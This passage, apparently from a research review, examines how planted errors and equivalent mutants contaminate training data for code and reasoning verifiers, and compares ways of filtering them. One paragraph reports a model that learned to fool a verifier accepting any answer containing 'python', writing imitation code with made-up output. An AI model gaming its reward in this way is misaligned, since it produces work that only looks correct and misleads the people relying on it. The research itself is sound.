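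Outside such controlled settings, false rejections seem to do more lasting harm. *TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. Training on the faulty rewards gave 51.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% after the rewards were repaired.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models with AceMath-7B-RM and with a second reward model, whose errors were more evenly split. Without their correction, the results on GSM8K were:

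| Source of rewards | False acceptances | False rejections | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rewards | 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 74.3% |
| Second reward model | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 72.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 70.9% |

AceMath's two error rates add up to less than the second reward model's, so if the errors were random, training with AceMath should have given better results. The results were worse, and for Llama much worse. Systematic false rejections would explain this, but the table doesn't prove it, because the reward models differ in other ways and the training left out clipping, the usual limit on the size of each update. In a shorter test with artificial noise, restoring clipping recovered about six points for Llama.

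Systematic false acceptances can be far worse. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and according to Gupta and Joshi its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under accurate rewards. Ordinary test suites also make this kind of mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that such a suite accepts the same wrong programs on every attempt, unlike the random flips in most noise experiments. If developers have to choose, a verifier that rejects too much is usually better than one a model can learn to fool.

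Egashira and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) for the finding that introducing verification errors harms reinforcement learning on code. This finding supports the general point that rewards need to be accurate, but not any claim about harmless edits.

### Planted errors may transfer poorly even with correct labels

A verifier trained on planted errors may do badly in use because some of its negatives are mislabeled, or because the planted errors are unlike the mistakes that models make. In the second case, the verifier would be learning from accurate labels to detect the wrong kinds of errors, so removing every harmless edit would not help.

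Some evidence favors this explanation. In RTLReviewBench, models missed natural bugs about three times as often as mutants, even though every mutant had failed a test. The benchmark evaluates models and doesn't train them, but its results show that performance on planted errors can overstate the ability to find real ones. CriticGPT, which was trained on planted bugs, learned to overlook kinds of errors that were rare among them.

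Zeng and colleagues saw no significant improvement from adding planted steps that were meant to be wrong. The steps may have been unrealistic, or too many of them may have been correct, but nobody counted the correct ones.

Training on planted errors can still help models find natural ones, though. OpenAI's critics did far worse on natural bugs when they trained without tampered code. But people wrote the planted bugs by hand, so the result may not hold for edits made by rule or by a language model.

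Unrealistic errors should mainly make a verifier miss natural mistakes, while mislabeled negatives should mainly make it reject correct work. But these effects can overlap. Even if all its labels are right, a verifier can learn to look for traces of editing. It will then miss natural mistakes, which have no such traces, and it may reject correct work that resembles edited text.

### An experiment that would separate the two causes

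To separate them, researchers would need material in which a program can decide whether each altered example is still correct. Short functions with few possible inputs would do, because the program could try every input. The researchers would plant errors by a single method, sort them into real errors and harmless edits, and train verifiers on four sets of data with the same correct originals:

| Training set | Examples of wrong work | Harmless edits |
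|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10,000 planted errors | None |
| Contaminated | The same 10,000 planted errors | 1,000, labelled "wrong" |
| Relabelled | The same 10,000 planted errors | The same 1,000, labelled "correct" |
| Natural | 10,000 mistakes that models made unprompted | None |

The contaminated and relabelled sets contain the same text and differ only in 1,000 labels. If the verifier trained on the contaminated set rejects more correct work, the labels are the cause. Repeating the comparison with 100, 300 and 3,000 harmless edits would show how much contamination a verifier can tolerate.

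All the labels in the clean and natural sets are correct. If the verifier trained on natural mistakes finds many more natural mistakes in new work than one trained on planted errors, the planted errors transfer poorly. If the relabelled set does better than the clean one, the likely reason is that seeing correct examples with traces of editing makes the verifier less likely to treat those traces as errors.

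The test data should include natural mistakes, ordinary correct work, and correct work in styles that are rare among the originals, where the theory predicts most of the damage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false rejections from 5% to 8%, the researchers would need about 1,050 correct examples for each verifier. They would also need several training runs per dataset to make sure that the difference wasn't due to chance in training.

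## Detecting equivalent mutants in code

If a function has only a few possible inputs, testing them all shows whether an edit is harmless. Most code has far too many inputs for this, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for every program. Practical methods therefore leave some mutants undecided or get some wrong.

If a detector classifies a harmless edit as a bug, a mislabeled negative stays in the verifier's training data, whereas discarding a real bug that the detector classified as harmless removes one example without making any label wrong.

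### Comparing compiled programs

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and an optimising compiler also simplifies the program. For example, it can delete an assignment whose value the program never uses, and turn both `x * 1` and `x / 1` into `x`. Two different source texts can therefore produce identical machine code.

*Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (Papadakis, Jia and colleagues) finds equivalent mutants by compiling the original and the mutant with the same settings and comparing the resulting files. If the files are identical, the two programs behave the same on every input, so the mutant is equivalent. If the files differ, the mutant may be a bug or a harmless edit that the compiler did not simplify away.

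Suppose a C program tests `n == -1`, where `n` comes from a library function that never returns anything lower. Changing the test to `n <= -1` is harmless. The compiler usually has no access to the library's source code, so it has to allow for lower values and produce different machine code for the two tests. Comparing the machine code would therefore not show that the edit is harmless. This edit is the C counterpart of the one that misled BugLab.

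In 1979, Baldwin and Sayward proposed detecting equivalent mutants by checking whether a known optimisation rule would turn the original program into the mutant, or the reverse. Offutt and Craft built such a tool for Fortran in 1994. Later accounts disagree about what share of equivalent mutants it detected. Papadakis and colleagues report 45%, but Schuler and Zeller report about 10%, as do Madeyski and colleagues.

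The newer method needs only an ordinary compiler, but how many mutants it finds depends on the optimisation settings. On a benchmark of 990 equivalent mutants that people had identified in 18 C programs, it found 101 (10%) with optimisation switched off and 301 (30%) at a standard optimisation level. The rate varied from 9% in one program to 100% in another. It found 45% of the mutants whose changed state never reached an output, 25% of those that never changed the state, and only 6% of those in unreachable code. Compilers remove unreachable code only if they can establish that it is unreachable.

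The method is fast enough for large datasets. Papadakis and colleagues applied it to 129,161 mutants from six large programs, and it took under three seconds per mutant at the compiler's highest optimisation level. Nearly all of that time was spent on compilation. Comparing the mutants with their originals took 260 seconds in total.

If 50 of 1,000 planted errors are equivalent and the comparison finds 30% of them, removing those 15 lowers the contamination rate from 5% to 3.6% without losing any real bugs. The remaining 35 are a skewed sample, because they tend to be edits whose harmlessness depends on facts the compiler can't determine, such as which values a library function can return.

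More elaborate proof methods can find more equivalent mutants. Offutt and Pan wrote the conditions for killing a mutant as mathematical constraints and looked for a contradiction, which would show that no input could kill it. They detected about 47% of the equivalent mutants, but the largest program they tested had 29 lines.

### Checking whether a mutant changes coverage

A mutant that changes how other parts of a program run is more likely to change the program's output. Schuler and Zeller used this to sort mutants that had survived all tests. They ran the tests on the original program and on each mutant, and counted how often each statement ran. If the counts differed in any method other than the mutated one, they classed the mutant as a real bug.

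They tried this on 140 surviving mutants from seven Java programs, which they had already classified by hand. They report a precision of 75% and a recall of 56%. Both figures refer to finding real bugs, not equivalent mutants, and correspond to these counts:

| | Coverage changed elsewhere | Coverage unchanged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 43 | 34 |
| Equivalent mutants | 14 | 49 |

Keeping only the mutants that changed coverage would lower the contamination rate among these survivors from 45% to 25%, but would discard 34 of the 77 real bugs.

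The method makes mistakes in both directions. In one program, some mutants stopped methods from caching their results. The methods then created new objects on every call, which changed coverage widely, but the objects they returned were still correct. Conversely, a bug can change a value that the program only passes along, without affecting which statements run. Schuler and Zeller therefore also compared the values that public methods returned. Using both signals raised recall to 61% but lowered precision to 70%.

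The size of the coverage change is also informative. Of the quarter of mutants that changed coverage in the most methods, 93% were real bugs, but that quarter contained only about 14 mutants. In a larger comparison across the seven programs, tests killed 76% to 97% of the mutants that changed coverage, compared with 5% to 58% of those that did not.

These results may not hold for errors planted by language models. Schuler and Zeller's tool made single small changes, such as replacing a number or leaving out a method call. A language model may rewrite a whole function so that it calls different helper functions, which changes coverage elsewhere even if the new function is correct.

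### Planting two errors at once

Another approach is to produce fewer equivalent mutants by combining two edits in one program, which is called a second-order mutant. If one edit is harmless and the other is a bug, the program is usually still wrong, so labeling it wrong is correct.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 single edits, of which 50 are harmless, and pairs them at random. On average, the 500 resulting programs divide as follows:

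| Edits in the program | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Two bugs | 451 |
| One bug and one harmless edit | 48 |
| Two harmless edits | 1 |

The contamination rate falls from 5% to about 0.2%. In practice it may fall less, because two bugs can cancel out. For example, one edit might add 2 instead of 1 to a total, and another might later subtract 2 instead of 1.

Madeyski and colleagues review several measurements of second-order mutants, which each combine two mutations. A 1992 study by Offutt found that only 0.53% to 1.4% of second-order mutants in Fortran programs were equivalent. In C programs, Papadakis and Malevris reduced the number of equivalent mutants by 86% to 88%, but tests designed to kill the second-order mutants were 11% to 15% worse at finding faults. Kintis and colleagues had smaller losses in Java, where one strategy removed 65.5% of the equivalent mutants and lost 1.75%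 of test effectiveness, and another removed 86.8% and lost 4.2%.

Test effectiveness falls because a test that exposes either bug kills the whole program, so the other bug may go untested. Examples with two bugs are also easier for a verifier than examples with one. If a verifier has an 80% chance of catching each bug independently, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of two. But Madeyski and colleagues cite evidence that most real faults can't be fixed by changing a single statement, so two edits may imitate natural bugs better than one.

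Pairing works only for labels that apply to the whole program. If the developer also marks each edited line as an error, all 50 harmless edits are still in the data, and 5% of the marked lines are mislabeled. The lower rate of equivalent programs would not help a verifier that learns to locate bugs.

### Language models as detectors

In a 2026 study, Shu and colleagues tested language models on 3,302 Java mutants from 19 programs and 1,088 C mutants from 18. They removed all comments, trained detectors on half of the mutants in each language and tested them on the other half. Their work extends a 2024 study of Java mutants by adding C mutants and newer models.

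The simplest approach was to show a model both versions and ask whether they were equivalent, allowing only "yes" or "no" as the answer. The most successful was to fine-tune a code encoder, which turns code into a list of numbers, together with a small classifier that uses those numbers to judge equivalence. Among models trained on a single language, UniXCoder did best on Java and CodeT5+ did best on C. UniXCoder has only 110 million parameters, and Shu and colleagues found that model size mattered little.

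They report scores averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, which makes the two kinds of mistake hard to see. But the averages and the sizes of the test sets are enough to work out the counts:

| Detector | Test language | Equivalent mutants found | Real bugs classed as equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked without examples | Java | 23 of 249 | 24 of 1,401 |
| UniXCoder, trained on Java | Java | 160 of 249 | 9 of 1,401 |
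| GraphCodeBERT, trained on both languages | Java | 170 of 249 | 14 of 1,401 |
| CodeT5+, trained on C | C | 438 of 453 | 11 of 91 |
| GraphCodeBERT, trained on both languages | C | 436 of 453 | 6 of 91 |

The C detectors found almost every equivalent mutant, but 83% of their test set was equivalent, far more than in any collection of newly planted errors. In a set of 1,000 mutants with 50 equivalents, a detector with UniXCoder's rates would remove 32 equivalents and 6 real bugs, lowering the share of equivalents from 5% to 1.9%. A detector with CodeT5+'s rates would remove 48 equivalents and 115 real bugs. That would lower the share to about 0.2%, but 70% of the discarded mutants would be useful examples.

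Training on both Java and C helped some detectors and not others. It raised the average combined score (F1-score) of models fine-tuned to answer a written question from 74% to 81% on Java and from 65% to 74% on C. The code encoders' average fell slightly, from 84.7% to 84.4% on Java and from 85.8% to 83.8% on C. (The paper's text gives much larger falls, but it seems to have repeated the other group's averages.) GraphCodeBERT, one of the encoders, improved on both languages and had the highest score on each, 87.6% on Java and 92.8% on C.

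This doesn't show that a detector works on a language it hasn't trained on, since the training data always included the test language. Shu and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to languages such as Python.

The detectors may also do worse on new programs. Shu and colleagues divided the mutants at random, not by program, so a detector could be trained on some mutants of a program and tested on others from the same one. Some answers may also have been predictable from the type of edit. On 146 C mutants made by inserting an absolute value, the best language model and a decision tree that used simple features, such as the type of edit, both classified every mutant correctly.

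In 37 of the 129 mistakes examined, the model misjudged the side effects of `++` or `--`, as when it accepted a change from `(int) fdist` to `(int) --fdist`, which lowers the result by one. In another 33, it misjudged which values satisfied a changed comparison, as when it treated a change from `>=` to `==` in collision-avoidance code as harmless. Another 32 depended on a constraint set by earlier lines of the same method, and 19 involved changes that required algebra to judge. The other 8 were reversed comparisons.

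GPT-4's poor result is weak evidence about current models. Shu and colleagues used a version from June 2023, did not let it reason before answering, and tested no reasoning models. In RTLReviewBench, newer models usually accepted the equivalent hardware modules, although they saw each one without the original.

The study also understates how well compiler comparison works. In C, it got a combined score of 10%, compared with 92% for CodeT5+, but Shu and colleagues counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer. When they classed those pairs as non-equivalent instead, every mutant that compiler comparison marked as equivalent was equivalent. Its findings of equivalence are therefore still the safest to act on, and a language model can classify the mutants it leaves undecided.

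### Meta's detector and its easy cases

ACH, Meta's tool for planting privacy bugs, asks Llama 3.1 70B whether two versions of a class always do exactly the same thing. If the model thinks they don't, it has to explain how they could behave differently. Foster and colleagues checked its answers against the mutants they had classified by hand. Precision here is the share of mutants flagged as equivalent that really were, and recall is the share of all equivalent mutants that the detector flagged:

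| What counts | Equivalents flagged | Equivalents missed | Real bugs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answers only | 56 | 72 | 2 | 97% | 44% |
| Unclear answers count as "equivalent" | 65 | 72 | 17 | 79% | 47% |
| Identical copies included | 161 | 72 | 17 | 90% | 69% |
| Added comments removed as well | 183 | 8 | 9 | 95% | 96% |

Most of the improvement from 47% to 96% recall came from mutants that a plain text comparison can identify as equivalent. Including identical copies added 96 of these, and removing comments turned another 93 equivalents into identical copies. Foster and colleagues therefore attribute the high scores to how easy most of the mutants were to judge, not to the model's skill at judging equivalence.

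The table's last row can't show how well the model handled the harder cases, the equivalent mutants whose code had changed. The audit and the identical copies together contain 233 equivalent mutants, but the last row includes only 191. A text comparison alone should have found 189 of the 233, more than the 183 that the last row reports for the whole system. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 44, the harder cases, the model recognised.

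The missed equivalents matter more for training data than they did for Meta. Before Meta added the step that removes comments, the detector classed 277 of the audited mutants as real bugs, and 72 of those (26%) were equivalent. At the same rate, about 1,200 of the 4,660 mutants that ACH passed on as real bugs would be equivalent. This estimate is rough because the audit covered four of Meta's platforms and sampled similar numbers from each.

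Meta could tolerate this because it used the mutants to generate tests. An equivalent mutant wasted some computing time, but no engineer had to review it, since no test could kill it. Foster and colleagues therefore preferred high precision, to avoid discarding bugs that might lead to useful tests. Someone training a verifier has the opposite priority, because discarded bugs are easy to replace.

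### Keeping only mutants that fail a test

The strictest common rule is to keep a mutant only if at least one test fails on it. This excludes every equivalent mutant if the original passes the same tests and the results are repeatable.

Two datasets from 2026 follow this rule. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) started from the 974 short Python problems in MBPP and made single changes to the reference solutions, such as swapping an operator or shifting a range by one. It kept only the mutants that failed a hidden test the reference passed, which left 7,358 mutants from 726 problems.

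*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) applied 20 types of edit to solutions from two benchmarks. It kept 27,928 mutants from BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external Python libraries, and 4,566 from HumanEval.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the mutants they discarded as semantic equivalents, but 49 of the 65 surviving mutants that Kiele and colleagues inspected were real bugs. Calling survivors equivalent does no harm if the developer only discards them, but relabelling them as correct would turn many bugs into positive examples.

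Discarding the survivors makes the training set easier, because subtle bugs are the ones that tests tend to miss. Suppose a developer plants 1,000 errors, and the tests catch 99% of the obvious bugs and 40% of the subtle ones:

| | Planted | Killed and kept | Surviving and discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious bugs | 800 | 792 | 8 |
| Subtle bugs | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Equivalent mutants | 50 | 0 | 50 |
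| Total | 1,000 | 852 | 148 |

The rule lowers the contamination rate from 5% to zero but also discards 98 real bugs, 90 of them subtle. Subtle bugs fall from 15.8% to 7% of the real bugs.

The same selection raises a verifier's test score without improving the verifier. If a verifier catches 95% of obvious bugs and 50% of subtle ones, it catches 87.9% of all the real bugs planted but 91.8% of those that the developer kept.

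With better tests, the developer would discard fewer subtle bugs. If the tests caught 80% of them instead of 40%, the developer would keep 120, and their share would be 13.2%. In Kiele and colleagues' experiment, a developer with only the few tests that Gemini had seen would have discarded 443 bugs that the larger set of tests caught.

Some very easy bugs pass a filter that only checks whether a program fails its tests, because a program that immediately crashes fails them too. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore blocked edits that would cause an obvious type error, such as subtracting one string from another.

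Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to remove clues that have nothing to do with correctness. They had a language model rewrite some of the mutants without fixing the bug, and kept a rewritten version only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant. This produced 9,585 additional programs for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval.

They looked for a pattern in a language model's internal activations that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. On BigCodeBench, a pattern derived from these mutants was very accurate on other mutants, but it did not transfer to choosing the correct program among the benchmark's own candidate solutions, which contain natural errors. Equivalent mutants can't explain this, because the filter had removed them. The mutants may have been too easy, or too unlike the mistakes that models make.

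A verifier can also learn to reject too much correct work even when all its buggy training examples contain real bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models to judge programs. The models received a fixed reward for answering "correct" and a different reward for answering "buggy" with an input that exposed the bug. In one experiment, the second reward was so high that trying to expose a bug in a buggy program at first earned three times as much on average as answering "correct". By the end of training, the share of correct programs accepted had fallen from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

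The developer doesn't have to discard all the survivors. In the example with 1,000 planted errors, compiler comparison might prove 15 of the 50 equivalents harmless. The developer could label those "correct", which would give the verifier examples of edited code that still works. Examining the other 133 survivors more closely would take about 11 hours at five minutes per mutant, the average time Kushigian and colleagues needed.

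### When the test is wrong

A correct program can fail a test because the test expects the wrong result. In a study from September 2025, 49% of the samples that failed synthetic tests passed tests written by people. Some of those samples may have had bugs that the human tests missed, but if even half of them were correct, about a quarter of all the failures would be correct samples mislabeled as incorrect.

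That rate may not apply to mutants, because developers check that the original code passes every test and remove any test it fails. This removes tests that expect a wrong answer where the original gives the right one. Without a trusted original, these mistakes would go undetected.

Even if the original has to pass a test, the test can still require something that the task leaves open. Suppose a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10, and the list is 3, 7, 4, 6. The original returns 3 and 7, while the mutant returns 4 and 6. A test that expects exactly 3 and 7 passes the original and fails the mutant, even though both are correct.

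Correct code can also fail a test because of how the test runs. A time limit may fail a program that is slow but correct, and a test that depends on random numbers may fail only occasionally. In RTLReviewBench, the timing of the simulation made six correct hardware modules fail. Foster and colleagues use a new test only if it passes repeatedly on the original code. This removes tests that fail at random but not tests that are consistently too strict.

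### Checking a counterexample

A counterexample is a specific input on which a program goes wrong. It gives more information than the label "failed", because someone can check the input and the output separately.

Bottman and Oblomkov's models had to supply a counterexample whenever they called a program buggy. A checking program accepts the counterexample if the original program runs on it without error and the mutant returns a different value, crashes or exceeds a time limit. In one example, the task is to find a given term of an arithmetic progression. The original calculates `a + (n - 1) * d`, and the mutant uses `n - 2` instead of `n - 1`. With `a = 1`, `d = 2` and `n = 5`, the original returns 9 and the mutant returns 7.

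This check can't wrongly confirm a bug in an equivalent mutant unless the mutant is too slow or the results vary between runs. But it counts any difference from the original program's output as a bug, even when both outputs are correct. In the task about numbers that add up to 10, it would accept the list 3, 7, 4, 6 as a counterexample to a correct mutant.

Checking against the specification avoids this. Two conditions have to hold: the task must allow the input, and the output must break one of the task's requirements. For the list above, the checker would confirm that 4 and 6 are both in the list and add up to 10, and so reject the counterexample. The three kinds of evidence give different results:

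| Mutant | Can fail a test based on the original's output | Differs from the original on some input | Breaks the specification on an allowed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | No | No | No |
| Returns another valid answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goes wrong only on excluded inputs | Yes, if a test uses one | Yes | No |
| Repairs a mistake in the original | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real bug that the existing tests miss | Not with the existing tests | Yes | Yes |

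The last row shows how counterexamples can also recover some of the subtle bugs that the killed-only rule discards. If someone finds an allowed input on which a surviving mutant gives a wrong answer, the developer can safely label the mutant "wrong". But failing to find such an input doesn't prove that the mutant is correct.

This check depends on how clearly the task defines a correct answer. A short program can confirm that two numbers add up to 10, but a person may have to judge whether an error message is acceptable. If the task is unclear, a counterexample may show only that the two programs differ.

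## Checking planted errors in reasoning and proofs

A step of ordinary reasoning can't be run like a program, so researchers judge whether an altered step is wrong by using a theorem prover, a model that tries to finish the solution, the final answer, or a reader. These checks use different standards of correctness, and each discards some real errors and keeps some harmless edits.

### Testing whether the new step follows

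Chi and Wang plant errors in chains of symbolic logic, where a prover can test whether a conclusion follows from the steps before it. A small example shows the procedure. Suppose that exactly one statement in each of these pairs is true:

- Ana has the key, or Ben has the key.
- Ben has the key, or the office is locked.
- The office is locked, or the meeting takes place.

Ana does not have the key. The correct chain and a corrupted one then run as follows:

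| Step | Correct chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben has the key | Ben does not have the key |
| 2 | The office is not locked | The office is locked |
| 3 | The meeting takes place | The meeting does not take place |

To corrupt step 1, the program treats "exactly one" as "both or neither". This error is the most common of the 11 types in Chi and Wang's training data, with 3,610 of the 20,000 examples. The prover then tries and fails to derive the new conclusion from the given facts, so the program keeps the example and works out steps 2 and 3 as if the new step 1 were true.

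Logic of this kind is simple enough that a program can settle every case. One of Chi and Wang's printed examples has 13 facts that can each be true or false, so a program can try all 8,192 combinations.

The check can also discard a real mistake. Suppose that Ben carries a passport or a driving licence, and that he carries a passport. Concluding that he also carries a licence confuses "or" with "and". But if the earlier steps already imply that he carries a licence, the program discards the example, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from those steps, not whether the reason given is valid. The check therefore loses some steps that give a bad reason for a sound conclusion, but it doesn't mislabel them.

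Chi and Wang don't apply this protection to four structural error types, which supply 4,299 of the 20,000 examples (21%). These include the redundant steps discussed earlier and steps that use a rule backwards. For a backwards step, the program confirms that the rule doesn't run in that direction, but the conclusion may still follow from other facts.

The check also happens before a language model translates the chain into English, and the translation can undo the error. In 3,609 examples, the planted mistake is to let both halves of an "exactly one" rule be true. If the translator writes the rule as "Ben has the key or the office is locked", a reader may take "or" to allow both, and the planted step is no longer clearly wrong. Chi and Wang instruct the translator to make clear that both sides can't be true, but they don't report checking the finished text.

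The translator also has information that identifies the wrong steps. Its instructions ban words that would reveal them, such as "invalid" and "unsupported", but its phrasing could still differ between correct and corrupted steps in ways that a verifier can learn.

### What the symbolic check achieved

Chi and Wang trained two small models as verifiers and had each one choose among eight answers to questions from seven sets of logic tasks. The average scores were:

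| Method of choosing | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without this training | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best comparison verifier | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Chi and Wang's verifier | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Most common answer | 0.574 | 0.540 |

The gains over the untrained models are clear, but those over the best comparison verifiers are small. The Llama verifier also may not have done better than taking the most common answer. The paper reports an average of 0.574 for that method, but the seven individual scores average 0.609, which would put it ahead of the verifier. At least one printed figure must be wrong, because on one task the method scores higher than a perfect selector would.

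Training on logic helped only a little with mathematics. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's average score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The verifier that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on human labels scored 56.5.

Chi and Wang didn't train a second verifier on data from the same pipeline with the rejected examples left in, so none of these results isolates the effect of the check. They also don't report how many examples the prover rejected, so it may have removed a large share of the planted errors or hardly any. The verifier improved from 0.545 with 5,000 examples to 0.591 with 20,000, so much of the gain might have come without the check.

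### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check proofs written in the language Lean. If an altered proof still passes the checker, it is still correct, provided that the edit left the theorem unchanged and the proof contains no placeholder for a missing part. The developer can then label the proof "correct" and use it as an example of edited work that is still sound.

A rejected proof is harder to interpret, because the checker also rejects sound mathematics written in outdated syntax. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Lean theorem statements, and 14,159 of the 70,832 altered statements did not compile. Most failures came from differences between versions of Lean and its library. One statement, for example, used an old name for the absolute value of a complex number.

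Wang and colleagues discarded everything that failed to compile. Labelling every rejected proof "wrong" instead would be correct if the task required a proof that works in the current version of Lean, but some of those labels would be mistaken if the verifier were meant to judge the mathematics.

### Trying to finish the solution

Most reasoning has no formal version to check, but a language model can test a planted error by trying to continue the reasoning from it. *SPC* applies this check to mathematical steps rewritten by its "sneaky generator". The model that wrote the original solution continues it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do.

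This check requires the solver to do well from the original step, which ordinary continuation labels do not require. If the solver then fails from the altered step, the change is a more likely cause than the difficulty of the problem.

*SPC* doesn't give the number of continuations. With eight, the chance that a step counts as an error would be:

| Altered step | Chance that one continuation succeeds | Chance that all eight fail |
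|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 75% | 0.002% |
| False step that the solver corrects half the time | 50% | 0.4% |
| True remark that makes no progress | 25% | 10% |
| Correct start to a method the solver rarely completes | 10% | 43% |
| False step that always misleads the solver | 0% | 100% |

The check almost never labels a simple rewording as an error, but it also discards nearly every false step that the solver can recover from. In the earlier problem about a sum of two squares, it would not count the false step "3 and −7" as an error. A verifier trained on such data would get few examples of this kind of mistake.

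A correct step is most likely to be mislabelled as an error when it loses the original step's progress. About 90% of *SPC*'s training data comes from problems that the solver got right in only one or two of four attempts. In these problems, the original step may contain the idea that makes the rest easy. If the generator replaces it with a true but useless remark, the solver's chance of success returns to roughly what it was at the start. If that chance is one in four, all eight continuations fail 10% of the time, and the valid remark is labelled "wrong".

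Between 21.5% and 33.6% of the generator's altered steps misled the solver, and the share rose as training went on. The rest were either harmless or recoverable, and this test can't separate the two.

An ablation shows why the generator, like the critic, needs this check. Without a training penalty for altered steps that failed to mislead the solver, the share that did mislead it fell from 21.5% to 12.1%. The theory predicts this drop if a generator earns nothing extra for making a real error, although some of the additional failures may have been real errors that the solver corrected.

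The finished critic shows no consistent sign of having learned to reject correct work. It accepted 67.8% of correct steps from PRM800K before adversarial training, 59.4% after one round and 74.8% after two. On DeltaBench, which uses longer solutions from reasoning models, acceptance rose from 45.9% to 68.4% in the first round and then stayed about the same. Mislabeled negatives could have caused the temporary fall on PRM800K, but *SPC* doesn't test this.

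### Requiring the final answer to change

Developers can save compute by completing each altered solution once and keeping it only if the final answer is wrong. If the reference answer is right, every solution they keep must contain an error. This is enough for a verifier that judges whole solutions, but not for one that judges steps, because the planted edit may have been harmless and the model that completed the solution may have made a new mistake later. The developer would then label the harmless edit as the error.

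The check also discards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. In the example with the key, a second mistake in step 2 would cancel the first, and the meeting would still take place. Flawed reasoning reaches the right answer most easily when there are few possible answers. If a false step makes the answer to a yes-or-no question random, the check discards half of the real errors. A verifier trained on the remainder may learn that a solution with a plausible answer has sound reasoning.

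Recchia and colleagues chose this standard for *FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers focus on errors serious enough to produce a wrong final conclusion. This suits research on overseers, who mainly need to avoid accepting bad answers. It suits process reward models less well, because they must also reject false steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

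### Asking a model to review the change

A language model can check a planted error in any subject, but the standard it enforces depends on its instructions. *FormalRx* requires a Lean statement to match a description in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received 17,825 matching pairs and altered the Lean statements, choosing from 28 categories of error. Of the altered statements, 56,673 compiled. The same model then compared each of these with its original and classified the difference again, and 52,521 passed this check.

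This second pass removed 4,152 statements, or 7%. Wang and colleagues describe its main purpose as settling which category an error belonged to, but a harmless edit can also fit a category. For example, "redundant premise" covers any added condition that the description doesn't mention. Adding "*n* is at least 0" to a theorem about natural numbers fits this definition but doesn't change the theorem's meaning.

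A statement can also be true without matching its description. One description says that two solutions of a recurrence, a rule that computes each term from earlier ones, are equal exactly when they agree on a certain number of initial terms. If each term is the sum of the previous two, that number is two. The altered statement requires agreement on one more term, but it is still true because solutions that agree on the first three terms also agree on the first two. The label "mismatch" is therefore right for a verifier that compares statements with descriptions, but wrong for one that judges whether a theorem is true.

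Another altered statement is a real mismatch, but an answer check would discard it because the answer stays the same. The original problem asks for the smallest *n* such that any *n* numbers from 1 to 50 include the three sides of a right triangle. The edit removes 50 from the set. Wang and colleagues note that the answer may change, but it is still 42. Leaving out 5, 8, 9, 16, 20, 24, 35 and 36 from the numbers 1 to 49 gives 41 numbers with no such triangle.

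Experts then reviewed samples of the model's work and approved 188 of 240 planted errors (78%) and 207 of 240 second-pass judgments (86%). Failures included errors of the wrong category and edits that did no harm, so these figures don't give a contamination rate. In a separate check of 200 finished examples, 196 had the right label. With a sample of that size, the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

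### A filter for edits that are not errors

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, built a filter aimed more directly at harmless edits. They planted errors in 74 research papers from eight fields to test automated reviewers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. For each edit, Claude saw the surrounding text and up to five short passages about the same quantity or claim, and answered four questions:

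1. Is the altered text well formed?
2. Is there evidence to judge it against?
3. Does the edit contradict that evidence?
4. Is the edit merely cosmetic or similar to a typing mistake?

An edit passed only if the answers to the first three questions were yes and the answer to the fourth was no. The third question filters out changes that are not errors, such as changing a parameter to another value within its permitted range. The fourth filters out changes such as renaming the index of a sum from *i* to *j*.

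The filter keeps an error only if a reader could identify it from the paper itself. It therefore discards some real errors, such as a misreported sample size that nothing else in the paper contradicts. This loss is acceptable in training data, since a verifier that sees only the paper couldn't detect such an error either. An edit to the method can pass the filter without contradicting the rest of the paper if the new text describes an obvious flaw, such as reporting only the most favourable of several runs.

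This filter and the removal of duplicates reduced the 3,577 edits that had passed an earlier formatting check to 3,365. One of the researchers then examined 40 of these, ten from each of four types, and judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. The four types were not equally common in the benchmark, and adjusting for this puts the share of clearly valid errors at about 80%.

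The filter therefore removed at most 6% of the edits and left about 20% that were doubtful or wrong. Some of these had formatting faults, such as one that turned 5 × 10⁻⁶ into "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". Others made claims that nothing in the paper clearly contradicted, which the second and third questions should have caught. The researcher saw the generator's explanation of each error and Claude's evidence for it, which may have made the edits look more convincing.

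### Shared blind spots

A model that plants an error would usually label the new text as wrong. Edits that leave the text correct are therefore mostly mistakes in the model's judgment, and it may repeat them if asked to check its edits. A different model is a more useful checker if it makes different mistakes.

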